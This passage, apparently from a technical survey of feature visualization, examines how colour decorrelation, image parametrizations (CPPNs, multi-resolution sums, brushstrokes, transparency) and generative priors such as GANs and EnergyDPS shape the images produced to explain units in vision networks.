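These results are for single steps on one pixel. In a longer run, the tints may partly correct themselves because the gradient changes with the image. But reproducing the colours of a published visualization requires knowing which square root the program used, and the term "decorrelated colour" does not specify it.

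### Three sources of colour

When a visualization is orange, the colour may come from the unit, the scaling of the axes, or the final conversion to valid pixel values.

The unit's colour preference appears in the gradient. A simple way to test it is to replace each colour in the finished image with a grey of the same brightness and run the network again. If the activation hardly falls, the colour contributed little, however vivid it looked. Rotating all the hues shows whether the unit depends on that particular colour or just on some contrast between colours. Both checks are worth repeating on photographs that activate the unit, because the optimized image lies outside the network's normal range of inputs.

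**The scaling of the axes** affects how soon each colour appears. Under Adam with principal axes, brightness, orange–blue and magenta–green initially change at rates in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1. Under plain ascent, brightness initially changes 48 times as fast as magenta–green. These factors multiply the frequency weights from the previous section, so under Adam a fine green texture with 60 cycles across the image changes about 400 times more slowly at first than a single broad wave of light and dark. In a short run, a unit that detects such a texture could easily look like a detector of something grey or brown. The scaling also gives the random starting image faint tints in the same proportions.

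The final conversion changes hues as well as limiting them. Lucent passes each channel through a sigmoid separately. If the values before the sigmoid are (0.2, 0.1, −0.1), the hue is 40°, between orange and yellow. Multiplying all three by 30 shifts the hue to 57°, almost pure yellow, because red and green are then both close to their maximum. If the values are pushed far enough, any colour ends up near one of eight extremes: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. Long runs and high learning rates therefore tend to give garish colours, even if the unit responds more strongly to muted ones. Some programs add the average colour of the training photographs before the sigmoid, which shifts the starting point away from neutral grey. *Horama*, serre-lab's library implementing MACO, has a separate setting for the range of final values and comes with instructions to match it to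 the model's preprocessing.

A mistake in that preprocessing can swap colours. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a student project from 2021, visualizes the VGG19 classifier from the Keras library. Keras's VGG19 takes channels in the order blue, green, red, but the project's code prepares images for a different network, which takes red first. As a result, the network received blue where a person sees orange in the image.

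### Comparisons that switch colour on and off

The cleanest test would change only the colour matrix and keep the network, unit, starting image, transformations and Fourier weights fixed. In Lucent, `fft` and `decorrelate` are separate options, so four runs would cover every combination of the two.

The best-known comparisons change more than colour. The Lucid tutorial's comparison, described in the first section, switched both the Fourier and colour options at once, so either or both could explain the higher score. *Feature Visualization* isolates colour in one respect: it shows the direction of steepest descent before and after decorrelating the channels. Like the arithmetic above, this shows that a single step differs, but not how different the finished images would be.

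The student project hints that shapes can survive without either change. It ran ten steps of plain RGB ascent from random pixels and compared the result with the picture of the same VGG19 unit in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of visualizations. The project describes the two images as "Not identical, but clearly the same feature". The comparison covers only one unit and was made by eye, and it is weak evidence about colour because of the swapped channels.

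None of these comparisons isolates the effect of colour decorrelation on finished images. There is good mathematical reason to expect it to affect hue and saturation, especially for green and magenta, but measuring the typical size of the effect in a real network would require the four-run experiment. Ideally, the experimenter would also measure each unit's colour tuning separately, by showing the network plain patches and gratings in many hues and recording the unit's activation. If a visualization method then recovered the hues that activate the unit most, there would be more evidence for the method than the pleasant colours of its images.

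### When the image is not a photograph

ImageNet's colour matrix is suited to images whose three channels record red, green and blue light. Some satellite images replace one of these channels with near-infrared. Healthy leaves are bright in near-infrared and dark in red, so those two channels may even be negatively correlated.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 microscopy images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Each of the three input channels showed a different fluorescent dye, one each for cell nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes. The channels are separate measurements, and any colours assigned to them are a convention.

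Park and colleagues visualized sparse-autoencoder features by optimizing scaled Fourier coefficients for 2,048 steps of Adam. They do not mention decorrelating colours. They clamped values to between −3.5 and 3.5, rather than using a sigmoid, to match the network's normalized training images. They also penalized absolute pixel values, which favours the dark backgrounds typical of fluorescence images, and displayed each channel separately so that no one had to interpret mixed colours. For each feature, they tried all 48 combinations of four frequency-decay powers, four amounts of jitter and three random starts.

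Leaving out the ImageNet matrix was the right choice here. Suppose a feature responds only to mitochondria, so that its gradient is (0, 1, 0). Under plain ascent, ImageNet's covariance would turn this into a step proportional to (0.92, 1, 0.95), adding nuclei and lysosomes almost as strongly as mitochondria. Park and colleagues report that some of their images show mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. With the ImageNet matrix, that overlap could have come from colour correlations in ImageNet's photographs.

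A matrix measured on the neurons would avoid using the wrong statistics, but it would still favour dye combinations that are common in the data. That may be acceptable if the goal is a realistic picture. Keeping the channels independent gives clearer evidence when testing whether a feature depends on two structures occurring together.

Brain scans usually have a single intensity channel, so there is no colour to decorrelate. Eitel and colleagues optimized intensity images from random noise with a penalty on absolute values. They also applied "jitter", by which they mean a random change of brightness rather than the small shift usual in this literature, and it altered the contrast of their results. They suspect that their edge-preserving filter smoothed the images too heavily because the background had low pixel values. Settings developed for photographs can therefore fail on scans for reasons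 unrelated to colour.

Some medical classifiers start from a network trained on ImageNet and copy one grey scan into all three channels. Every real input then has equal red, green and blue values at each pixel, but feature visualization that optimizes the channels separately can still produce colours that no scan contains. Optimizing a single channel and copying it into all three prevents this.

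## Images built from several scales, smooth functions or brushstrokes

A program can also build an image from larger parts: a single formula for the whole picture, layers of different sizes, or brushstrokes. These parametrizations don't need a generator trained on photographs, so any structure they add comes from their geometry.

### Two encodings for the same classes

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolution instead of gradients to make images for the same classes under two encodings. The program keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each iteration it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the classifier. The new image replaces the current best for any class where it scores higher.

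The direct encoding stored an ImageNet picture as 256 by 256 pixels with three numbers each, and mutations changed each number independently. The indirect encoding was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the position $(x, y)$ of a pixel and returns its colour. Its nodes compute sines, Gaussians, sigmoids or linear functions. Passing $x$ through a Gaussian makes the picture symmetrical horizontally, and passing $y$ through a sine makes it repeat vertically. Every CPPN started with no hidden nodes, and evolution added them over time.

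The team tested LeNet, which recognizes digits, and AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier:

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence | Typical image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% | Static |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% | Strokes and bars |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% | Static |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% | Regular coloured patterns |

AlexNet's median confidence on photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, about the same as for the CPPN images. The CPPN images often contained something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange on blue for "starfish", but people would not have named the class without the label.

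The low score for pixels reflects the search method more than it reflects AlexNet. Pixel images reached 99% confidence for 45 classes, and gradient ascent on pixels reached 99.99%. Random changes to thousands of separate pixels mostly cancel out, while a change to one CPPN weight alters the whole picture in a coordinated way. The mutation rate also started at 10% and halved every 1,000 generations, so a mutation changed about 20,000 of the image's 196,608 numbers at first, but only about one by generation 14,000. The pixel search therefore gained little from its last few thousand generations.

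CPPNs can draw recognizable things. On the website Picbreeder, where visitors choose which images will have offspring, people have evolved CPPN pictures that both they and AlexNet can recognize. The images evolved to score highly on AlexNet were unrecognizable because AlexNet gave high scores to patterns that showed much less than a whole object.

The source of the repetition in these images is less clear, since CPPNs repeat patterns easily. When the team removed some of the copies by hand, AlexNet's confidence fell slightly for many images. Some of the repetition therefore raised AlexNet's confidence, but because the drops were small, the rest may have come from the CPPN encoding.

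CPPN images also share a style unrelated to their class. When AlexNet was retrained with an extra class containing 9,000 evolved CPPN images, it put 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures in that class, although it had never seen any like them.

AlexNet gave unusually low confidence to the images made for dog and cat classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggest that AlexNet had learned these classes better because it had seen so many dogs and cats, or that it was hard to find an image that scored higher for one breed than for all the similar breeds. The encoding may also have contributed, because irregular fur is hard to write as a compact function of position.

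### Training a CPPN by gradient ascent

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* replaces evolution with gradient ascent on the CPPN's weights. The trained CPPN gives a colour for any position, so it can render the image at any resolution.

The article reports that deeper CPPNs produce finer detail than shallow ones. A sine wave shows how. Suppose one layer computes $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ completes one cycle across the image, and the next layer multiplies this by 3 and takes the sine again:

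$$\sin(3\sin\theta) \approx 0.68\sin\theta + 0.62\sin 3\theta + 0.09\sin 5\theta$$

The second layer adds a wave with three cycles that is nearly as strong as the original, and further layers can add finer waves in the same way. If the second layer used an S-shaped activation function, the wave would have flatter tops and steeper sides, so the picture would have broad bands with sharper edges.

The article also observes that major patterns appear early in a run and details emerge later. Each weight affects the colour at every position, and changing one usually makes nearby positions brighten or darken together. In *I-INR*, Haider, Ali and colleagues describe a spectral bias in networks that map positions to values, which limits how much high-frequency detail these networks keep.

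Some newer networks of this type are designed to capture fine detail. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, used one whose early layers hold low frequencies and whose deeper layers hold high ones. During the run, they moved the highest learning rate from the early layers to the deeper ones, so broad shapes again formed before detail.

### Sums of images at several resolutions

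Multi-resolution parametrizations grew out of the Laplacian pyramid, which Burt and Adelson introduced in 1983 to analyse existing images. If $G_0$ is the image and each $G_{k+1}$ is a smaller, blurred copy of $G_k$, then, as NVIDIA's documentation puts it, level $k$ of the pyramid is

$$L_k = G_k - u(G_{k+1}),$$

where $u$ enlarges the smaller copy to the size of the larger. Each level holds the detail that the next copy loses. For a row of pixels (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6), averaging in pairs gives (0.3, 0.7). Enlarging that gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7), and the detail is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Adding the detail to the enlarged copy restores the row.

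To use this idea as a parametrization, a program starts with layers of adjustable numbers and adds them up to make the image. *Lucid* can combine low-resolution arrays in this way, and Computer Vision News (2018) compares the result to a generalized Laplacian pyramid. Whitaker's library imstack, whose page has the title *Represent an image as a stack of different sized tensors*, starts with a layer of 32 by 32 pixels and doubles the size for each further layer. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use sizes from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

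$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, and the tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The sum works as a preconditioner and doesn't rule out any image, since the largest layer could produce any image by itself.

A row of eight pixels can be built by adding layers of 1, 2, 4 and 8 values, each enlarged to eight pixels by copying its values. If the gradient brightens every pixel equally, the single value in the smallest layer receives the summed gradient of all eight pixels, and each value in the next three layers receives that of four, two and one pixels respectively. One step of plain ascent then moves every pixel $8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15$ times as far as a step taken directly on the pixels. If the gradient alternates in sign from one pixel to the next, it cancels in every layer except the largest,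 and the step is the same as on pixels. For a picture of eight by eight pixels, the factors are 85 and 1.

The spacing of the sizes determines how strongly the sum favours broad patterns. If each size is twice the previous one, the factor falls to about a quarter each time the frequency doubles, as it does for scaled Fourier coefficients under plain ascent. Using every size from 1 to 224 adds many large layers, so the factor falls only to about half.

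Fort and Whitaker report that the energy in a generated image falls as $1/f^2$, as in photographs, and take this as a sign that their method leads to natural-looking solutions. But they used plain gradient steps, and with their spacing, a gradient of pure static would also produce an image with roughly that spectrum. We can therefore learn little from the spectrum about what the network contributed.

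### What changing only the decomposition did

Fort and Whitaker applied their method to CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching vectors to images and their captions. Their objective was the cosine similarity between the image's vector and a text prompt's vector. They ran 100 steps, each averaging over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels.

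Fort and Whitaker compare three versions side by side. Plain pixel optimization gives adversarial patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models gives some structure but no coherent picture. Replacing the pixels with the sum of resolutions, while keeping everything else, gives a natural-looking image, and only this last step isolates the effect of the parametrization. The evidence is pictures without scores, but the visible difference is large. They add that the sum of resolutions also fails without the shifts and noise.

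They conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models", meaning models trained to recognize images, not make them. On this view, these models could always have yielded recognizable images, but pixel optimization failed to find them. A sum of images at several resolutions contains no information about volcanoes, so when the method produces an erupting volcano, the shape must come from CLIP. CLIP was trained on captioned images and isn't an ordinary classifier, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, had already used the same kind of sum to make images from ordinary pretrained classifiers.

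The word "all" is too strong, though. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models produced poor images for no obvious reason, and they have no full theory of why the method works. Many of their published pictures also used additional prompts, some to add effects such as volumetric lighting and others to discourage CLIP from spelling out the prompt in letters. Those pictures may differ from what a single target would produce.

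D’Orazio and colleagues got less favourable results for Direct Ascent Synthesis when they compared several ways of making images from CLIP, using 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO collection of photographs. With one CLIP model, it had an FID of 161.8 (lower is better), worse than the 140.1 of an earlier pixel-based method. With three models, its FID was 121.6. The pixel images also matched their captions much better according to CLIP (61.4 against 22.7 for Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model). The programs differed in more than the parametrization, so these results do not disprove the improvement seen in the side-by-side pictures, but they suggest that it may not be reliable across prompts.

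D'Orazio and colleagues' own method scored 72.5. It started each run from a blurred photograph with a similar caption and steered the result towards real images, so the position-to-colour network may account for only part of this score.

### Brushstrokes

*Neural Painters* (2019) describes an image as a series of brushstrokes. Each stroke has 12 numbers: the pressure at the start and end, the brush size, three colour values, and the coordinates of three points that define a curve. Two hundred strokes therefore take 2,400 numbers, compared with 150,528 for the pixels of a typical ImageNet input. The painting program that draws the strokes is not differentiable, so *Neural Painters* trains a network to imitate its strokes and passes the gradient through that network.

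The paper optimizes strokes for ImageNet classes such as "panda", usually with several classifiers at once to reduce the effect of any one classifier's quirks. The pictures depend heavily on the number of strokes, the imitation network and the choice of classifiers. For example, one kind of imitation network smooths out the dotted texture of large strokes. In another experiment, the paper optimizes strokes to match only the content of a photograph. The medium alone then determines the style, and limiting the brush to greys changes that style completely. Curved streaks in a painted panda are therefore no evidence that the "panda" unit responds to streaks.

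### Transparency

The semi-transparent images in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, which an earlier section introduced, can mark the regions that matter to a neuron. The program blends the picture $I$ with a background $B$ according to each pixel's opacity $\alpha$:

$$x = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)B$$

With random backgrounds, a transparent area means that its content could be almost anything, whereas a transparent pixel over a fixed black background would be the same as a black one. Smooth-noise backgrounds worked as well as real photographs. The method is most useful for single neurons, because visualizing a whole channel leaves no unimportant regions.

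Multiplying the activation by one minus the average opacity penalizes each opaque region. At an average opacity of 0.5, making another tenth of the image opaque increases the product only if it raises the activation by more than 25%. At 0.2, a rise of about 14% is enough. A region can therefore turn transparent even though it raises the activation slightly, and a different formula would put the border between opaque and transparent regions elsewhere.

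### When something is missing

A feature visualization will lack patterns that its parametrization cannot easily express. Suppose a unit responds only to fine, irregular speckle. A small CPPN would produce bands or regular stripes, a brushstroke painter would produce streaks, and a short multi-resolution run would produce mostly broad shapes. None of these images would show the speckle, however strongly the unit responds to it.

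This makes failed visualizations difficult to interpret, as Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They applied the multi-resolution method to Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts text and images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the model's internal vector at a chosen layer and optimized an image to produce a similar vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed, with a hint about the category. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognized about half of the animals, but it recognized almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Wybitul and colleagues say that those concepts may have no visual counterpart in the model, or that their method may be unable to find it. They add that the method may be too restrictive and miss matches that take other forms. The successes also need careful interpretation, because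 people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 did, and some images contained written words instead of a picture.

Fitting the same parametrization to real photographs that strongly activate the unit, using the same number of steps, can help narrow down the cause. If the copies activate the unit much less than the originals, the parametrization is probably losing something the unit responds to. If they activate it about as strongly, the parametrization can express what the unit responds to, and the problem is more likely in the objective or the search.

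## Generative priors: GANs and diffusion models

A generative prior is an image generator trained on photographs. The generator $G$ turns a code $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$, and the program adjusts the code using the gradient of the unit's activation, passed back through the generator. The images look more realistic than those from any parametrization in the earlier sections, but it is harder to tell which details come from the unit.

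### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that had learned to rebuild images from fc6, a late layer of the classifier CaffeNet that summarizes each image in 4,096 numbers. Training rewarded the generator for matching the original image's pixels and its activations in an earlier CaffeNet layer, and for fooling a discriminator. Generators trained against a discriminator are called generative adversarial networks, or GANs.

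To visualize a unit, the program keeps both networks fixed and solves

$$\max_z \; a(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\|,$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. It also clips each number in the code to a range measured on real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

As in the second section, a gradient step moves the image along $JJ^\top \nabla_x a$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the generator. An image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 colour values, but the code has only 4,096 numbers, so at any moment the image can change in at most 4,096 independent directions, less than 3% of the total. The generator therefore both constrains the image and preconditions the gradient, in ways it learned from photographs.

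Generators that inverted CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those that inverted fc6 produced whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the program has to adjust many areas separately, and none of them determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. The numbers in an fc6 code describe the whole image. The convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make them harder to optimize.

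The team chose the settings that gave the best-looking images and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was. They also compared the images with the nearest training photographs, in pixels and in eight layers of CaffeNet, and found no evidence of copying.

### Adding a pull towards probable images

This method tends to produce the same picture repeatedly. For the class "cardoon" (a thistle-like plant), it nearly always gave a close-up of one plant on a green background. Photographs of cardoons vary much more, although the nine that activate the unit most are also close-ups.

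Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, changed the update to

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(z_t) - z_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_z \log P(\text{class} \mid G(z_t)) + \text{noise}.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term uses a denoiser $R$, a network that removes noise from its input, to pull the code towards more probable codes. The $\epsilon_2$ term raises the classifier's probability for the chosen class. The noise has standard deviation $\epsilon_3$ and is meant to keep the search moving between different images.

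A denoiser can do this because the change it makes points towards more probable inputs. Suppose the clean data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has variance 0.01. The best denoiser then divides its input by 1.01. It turns an input of 2 into 1.980, and dividing the change by the noise variance gives −1.98. The true gradient of the log probability at 2 is −2, so the denoiser closely approximates the gradient without computing any probabilities.

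Several older methods are special cases of this update. Setting $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero gives unconstrained activation maximization. A denoiser that always returns zero gives L2 decay, which the earlier generator method applied to its codes.

In the version that gave the best images, $R$ generates the image $G(z)$ and passes it through AlexNet, a network nearly identical to CaffeNet, to get a new code. The cardoon images became about as varied as randomly chosen cardoon photographs. For an AlexNet unit that earlier work had called a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces, and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

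Nguyen and colleagues describe their procedure as sampling from a probability distribution, but in the best version $\epsilon_1$ was $10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2$ was 1 and the noise scale $\epsilon_3$ was $10^{-17}$. Adding $10^{-17}$ to a number near 1 changes nothing in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the noise can hardly explain the variety in the images, which probably comes from the denoiser and the different starting codes. The share of generated images that show a dog's face doesn't tell us how often a dog's face would activate the unit in photographs. The team also found that a large $\epsilon_1$ produced generic images instead of images of the chosen class, so the prior can override the unit.

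### Can the generator show what it never saw?

If the generator could produce only typical ImageNet photographs, its images would show little about a network that had learned something else. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this limitation by keeping the same generator and changing the network being visualized.

The generator trained on ImageNet produced clear, realistic images of scenes for an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of place. Its images for a network trained to recognize 101 human activities in video frames were recognizable but less sharp. That network had a heavily modified architecture, and its training images showed people in action instead of single objects, so either difference could be responsible.

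The network's architecture seems to affect image quality even when the training images are the same. Images were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for a 50-layer ResNet, although GoogLeNet and the ResNet are both more accurate than CaffeNet. The generator may fit CaffeNet best because it learned to invert CaffeNet, or gradients may pass less well through deeper networks. In either case, a poor image of a ResNet unit is not evidence that the ResNet learned a poor feature.

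In the most informative experiment, the team trained three new networks, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and another 1,000 classes containing altered versions of the same photographs. They cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The visualizations for ordinary classes usually had coherent objects, natural colours and sharp detail, while those for altered classes had cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

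Both groups of units were in the same network, and the team used the same generator for both, so the generator cannot explain why a cut-up bird appeared for one unit and a whole bird for the other. This is good evidence that the method can show large departures from normal photographs. It is weaker evidence about small details, because the alterations affected every photograph in a class, and a generator could reproduce them while still adding a plausible detail such as a twig.

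In a related experiment, the team tested why the images for some classes were untidy, such as a school bus partly out of the frame. Only 2% of ImageNet's school bus photographs show the whole bus in a standard pose, compared with 31% for table lamps, whose images were tidy. The team moved the standard photographs from five of the untidy classes into new classes and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The images for the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers, so the untidiness had reflected the training photographs.

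The generator drew the faces of people and animals badly. Nguyen and colleagues used their later method to find images that a captioning network would describe with a given sentence, but it failed for "people" and "giraffe", which are not ImageNet classes. A face missing from a generator's image is therefore weak evidence that the unit does not respond to faces.

### One best image or many typical ones

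Most of these methods search for a single best image. A regularizer acts as a prior (see the first section), so the optimizer returns the mode, or peak, of the combined distribution. That image can be unlike typical samples from the distribution.

A normal distribution in many dimensions shows how large the difference can be. If each of 4,096 numbers has mean 0 and variance 1, the mode is the point where all of them are zero. Nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ units from it, and the chance that a sample lies within 32 units is less than $10^{-250}$. Similarly, under a total variation prior with no unit to visualize, the most probable image is completely flat, but samples are full of random variation.

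Zhou and colleagues propose describing a unit by a whole distribution of images, $q$. The average activation $s(x)$ of images from $q$ should reach some target, and $q$ should otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The solution is

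$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\beta$ sets how strongly the unit's activation counts. To see why, note that every distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z.$$

For a fixed average activation, only the first term on the right can vary, and it is smallest when $q = q_\beta$.

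An example shows how $p$ and $\beta$ affect the result. Suppose the world contains 10,000 photographs, each with probability 0.0001. Of these, 9,000 are landscapes that don't activate the unit, 999 show dogs and activate it at 5, and one is a close-up of fur that activates it at 7. One further image, of static, has probability $10^{-8}$ and activates the unit at 12. The table gives the percentage of samples of each kind and the most probable image.

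| Setting | Landscapes | Dogs | Fur | Static | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 90 | 10 | 0.01 | about 0 | 10,000-way tie |
| $\beta = 1$ | 5.7 | 93.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | Fur |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.03 | 85.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 | Static |
| $\beta = 3$ | about 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 98.9 | Static |
| $\beta = 3$, static at $10^{-12}$ | about 0 | 70.6 | 28.5 | 0.9 | Fur |

At $\beta = 1$, the fur close-up is about seven times as probable as any one dog photograph, so an optimizer returns it. But because there are 999 dog photographs, a sampler returns one of them 94% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, the optimizer returns static, while most samples still show dogs. At $\beta = 3$, sampling gives static too, unless the prior makes static much rarer. Sampling therefore avoids unrepresentative peaks but still requires a good prior and a moderate $\beta$.

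In this example, the mode correctly shows that fur activates the unit more than a whole dog does, which is useful for finding the strongest natural stimulus. The samples are more informative about what usually activates the unit in photographs.

### EnergyDPS step by step

Nobody can list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in place of $p$. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling), adds a push towards higher activation:

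1. Fill the image $x_N$ with random noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on the current noisy image $x_i$ to get $u$, an estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable.
3. Use $u$ to predict the clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = \big(x_i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)u\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$. The number $\bar\alpha_i$ rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image.
4. Take an ordinary diffusion step, which mixes $x_i$ with $\hat{x}_0$ and adds a little fresh noise.
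5. Run $\hat{x}_0$ through the network under study and compute the unit's activation, $s(\hat{x}_0)$.
6. Pass the gradient back through the network and the diffusion model to $x_i$, and add $\zeta_i \beta \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$ to the result of step 4, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size. Skip this push if the activation is already above a preset cap.
7. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

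The network was a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The units were features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has an activation at every position on a 16 by 16 grid, and $s$ combined 30% of the largest value with 70% of the average of the positive values. Using the maximum alone was less stable. One image took 96 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 48 seconds for MACO, the phase-only Fourier method.

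EnergyDPS samples from $q_\beta$ only approximately. Computing the exact push would require averaging $e^{\beta s}$ over every clean image that could lie behind the noisy one. EnergyDPS instead averages the images themselves to get $\hat{x}_0$, then computes the activation of that blend. Suppose the noisy image could become a dog on the left or a dog on the right, and either would activate the unit at 5. The exact push is zero because both outcomes are equally good, but EnergyDPS evaluates an image with two faint dogs and pushes towards whatever makes that image activate the unit more. The cap also changes the target, because it removes the reward for activations above it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact push would give samples from $q_\beta$, and they acknowledge that EnergyDPS gives up exactness to avoid training an extra network for every feature.

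They also tested the method on points in a plane, where they could calculate $p$ exactly. At the same average activation, EnergyDPS stayed closer to $p$ than either optimization with a regularizer or choosing the most activating points from a finite sample. The regularizer was a weak baseline, though, because it favored points higher up in the plane, which had nothing to do with $p$.

With real images, the content varies with how strongly they activate the feature. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Strongly activating samples consistently showed a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more. A researcher who looked only at the most strongly activating samples might conclude that the feature detects balls and miss its weaker response to courts.

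### Steering with text prompts

*DiffExplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (2025) keep a text-to-image diffusion model unchanged and optimize its prompt so that the resulting images activate the unit. DiffExplainer adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt's words, and the adjusted vectors need not match any real word, while DEXTER chooses actual words.

In both cases, the program can reach only the distributions of images that some prompt produces. Zhou and colleagues call this an information bottleneck. They prove that if a prompt's distribution $q$ reaches the required average activation, then

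$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta).$$

A prompt that doesn't reproduce $q_\beta$ therefore always moves further from natural images than necessary. The inequality doesn't give the size of this gap, which is zero if a prompt reproduces $q_\beta$ exactly. The gap is probably small for "school bus", because the class has a name. It could be large for a feature that responds to mesh with a particular spacing, because a prompt for mesh may also add fences, gloves and the typical settings of both.

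The evidence from DINOv3 is mixed. For a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, the best image Zhou and colleagues got from DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, and DEXTER had mainly targeted class outputs, not features like this one. DiffExplainer reached 16.5 on the same feature. Across many features, however, its images showed different subjects from those in the dataset examples and in the images from MACO and EnergyDPS.

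Zhou and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the prompt. But DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, so the comparison changed the prior along with the search method. DiffExplainer's images do activate the features, so some may show real stimuli that the other methods missed.

### The same activation with different content

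Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment within EnergyDPS, without DiffExplainer or DEXTER. They added a second push towards images that matched a fixed text, so that the target became

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)}.$$

Here $f$ is CLIP's score for how well the image matches the text, and $\eta$ is its weight. The text described a great white shark swimming in clear blue water.

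The four published samples had activations of 16.8, 16.7, 17.7 and 16.1. Their text scores rose from 4.2 to 10.1, 31.3 and 40.8, and their content changed markedly. Rewarding images for matching the pixels of a reference photograph instead of the text made the samples resemble the photograph, while the feature's activation stayed about the same.

They conclude that an added objective can change what a visualization is about even when the activation stays fixed. This is a fair warning to anyone who steers with text, though the evidence is a few images of selected features. The experiment also raises a problem for EnergyDPS itself. Taking logarithms of the target gives

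$$\log q(x) = \log p(x) + \beta s(x) + \eta f(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The prior enters this sum in the same way as the text score. If very different images can activate a feature at about 16, the activation leaves much of the picture undetermined, and another term has to determine the rest. With $\eta = 0$, that term is the diffusion model's prior, which favors images like its training photographs.

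In an appendix to the same paper, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces and visualized the same 100 features. One image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the results, and that an explanation should be understood relative to the chosen prior. They report only these scores, which measure how good the images look. To tell what came from the prior, we would also need to know whether the features showed the same patterns under both models, or whether wings and tennis balls turned into parts of faces.

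### Which details come from the generator

Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" unit is stronger evidence that the unit has learned to respond to grass than grass in a photograph would be. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it. In a 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues listed this as an open problem and warned that a powerful prior may make misleading images more likely.

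The formula for $q_\beta$ shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a unit responds to birds and is completely indifferent to branches, and 80% of the bird images in $p$ include a branch. The factor $e^{\beta s}$ is the same for a bird with a branch and a bird without one, so it cancels when we compare them:

$$q_\beta(\text{branch} \mid \text{bird}) = p(\text{branch} \mid \text{bird}) = 0.8.$$

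Raising $\beta$ produces more birds, but 80% of them still have branches. An optimizer can make this worse. If it chooses between two images, one with a branch (probability 0.8) and one without (probability 0.2), it picks the one with the branch every time. A tendency in the photographs then looks like a requirement of the unit.

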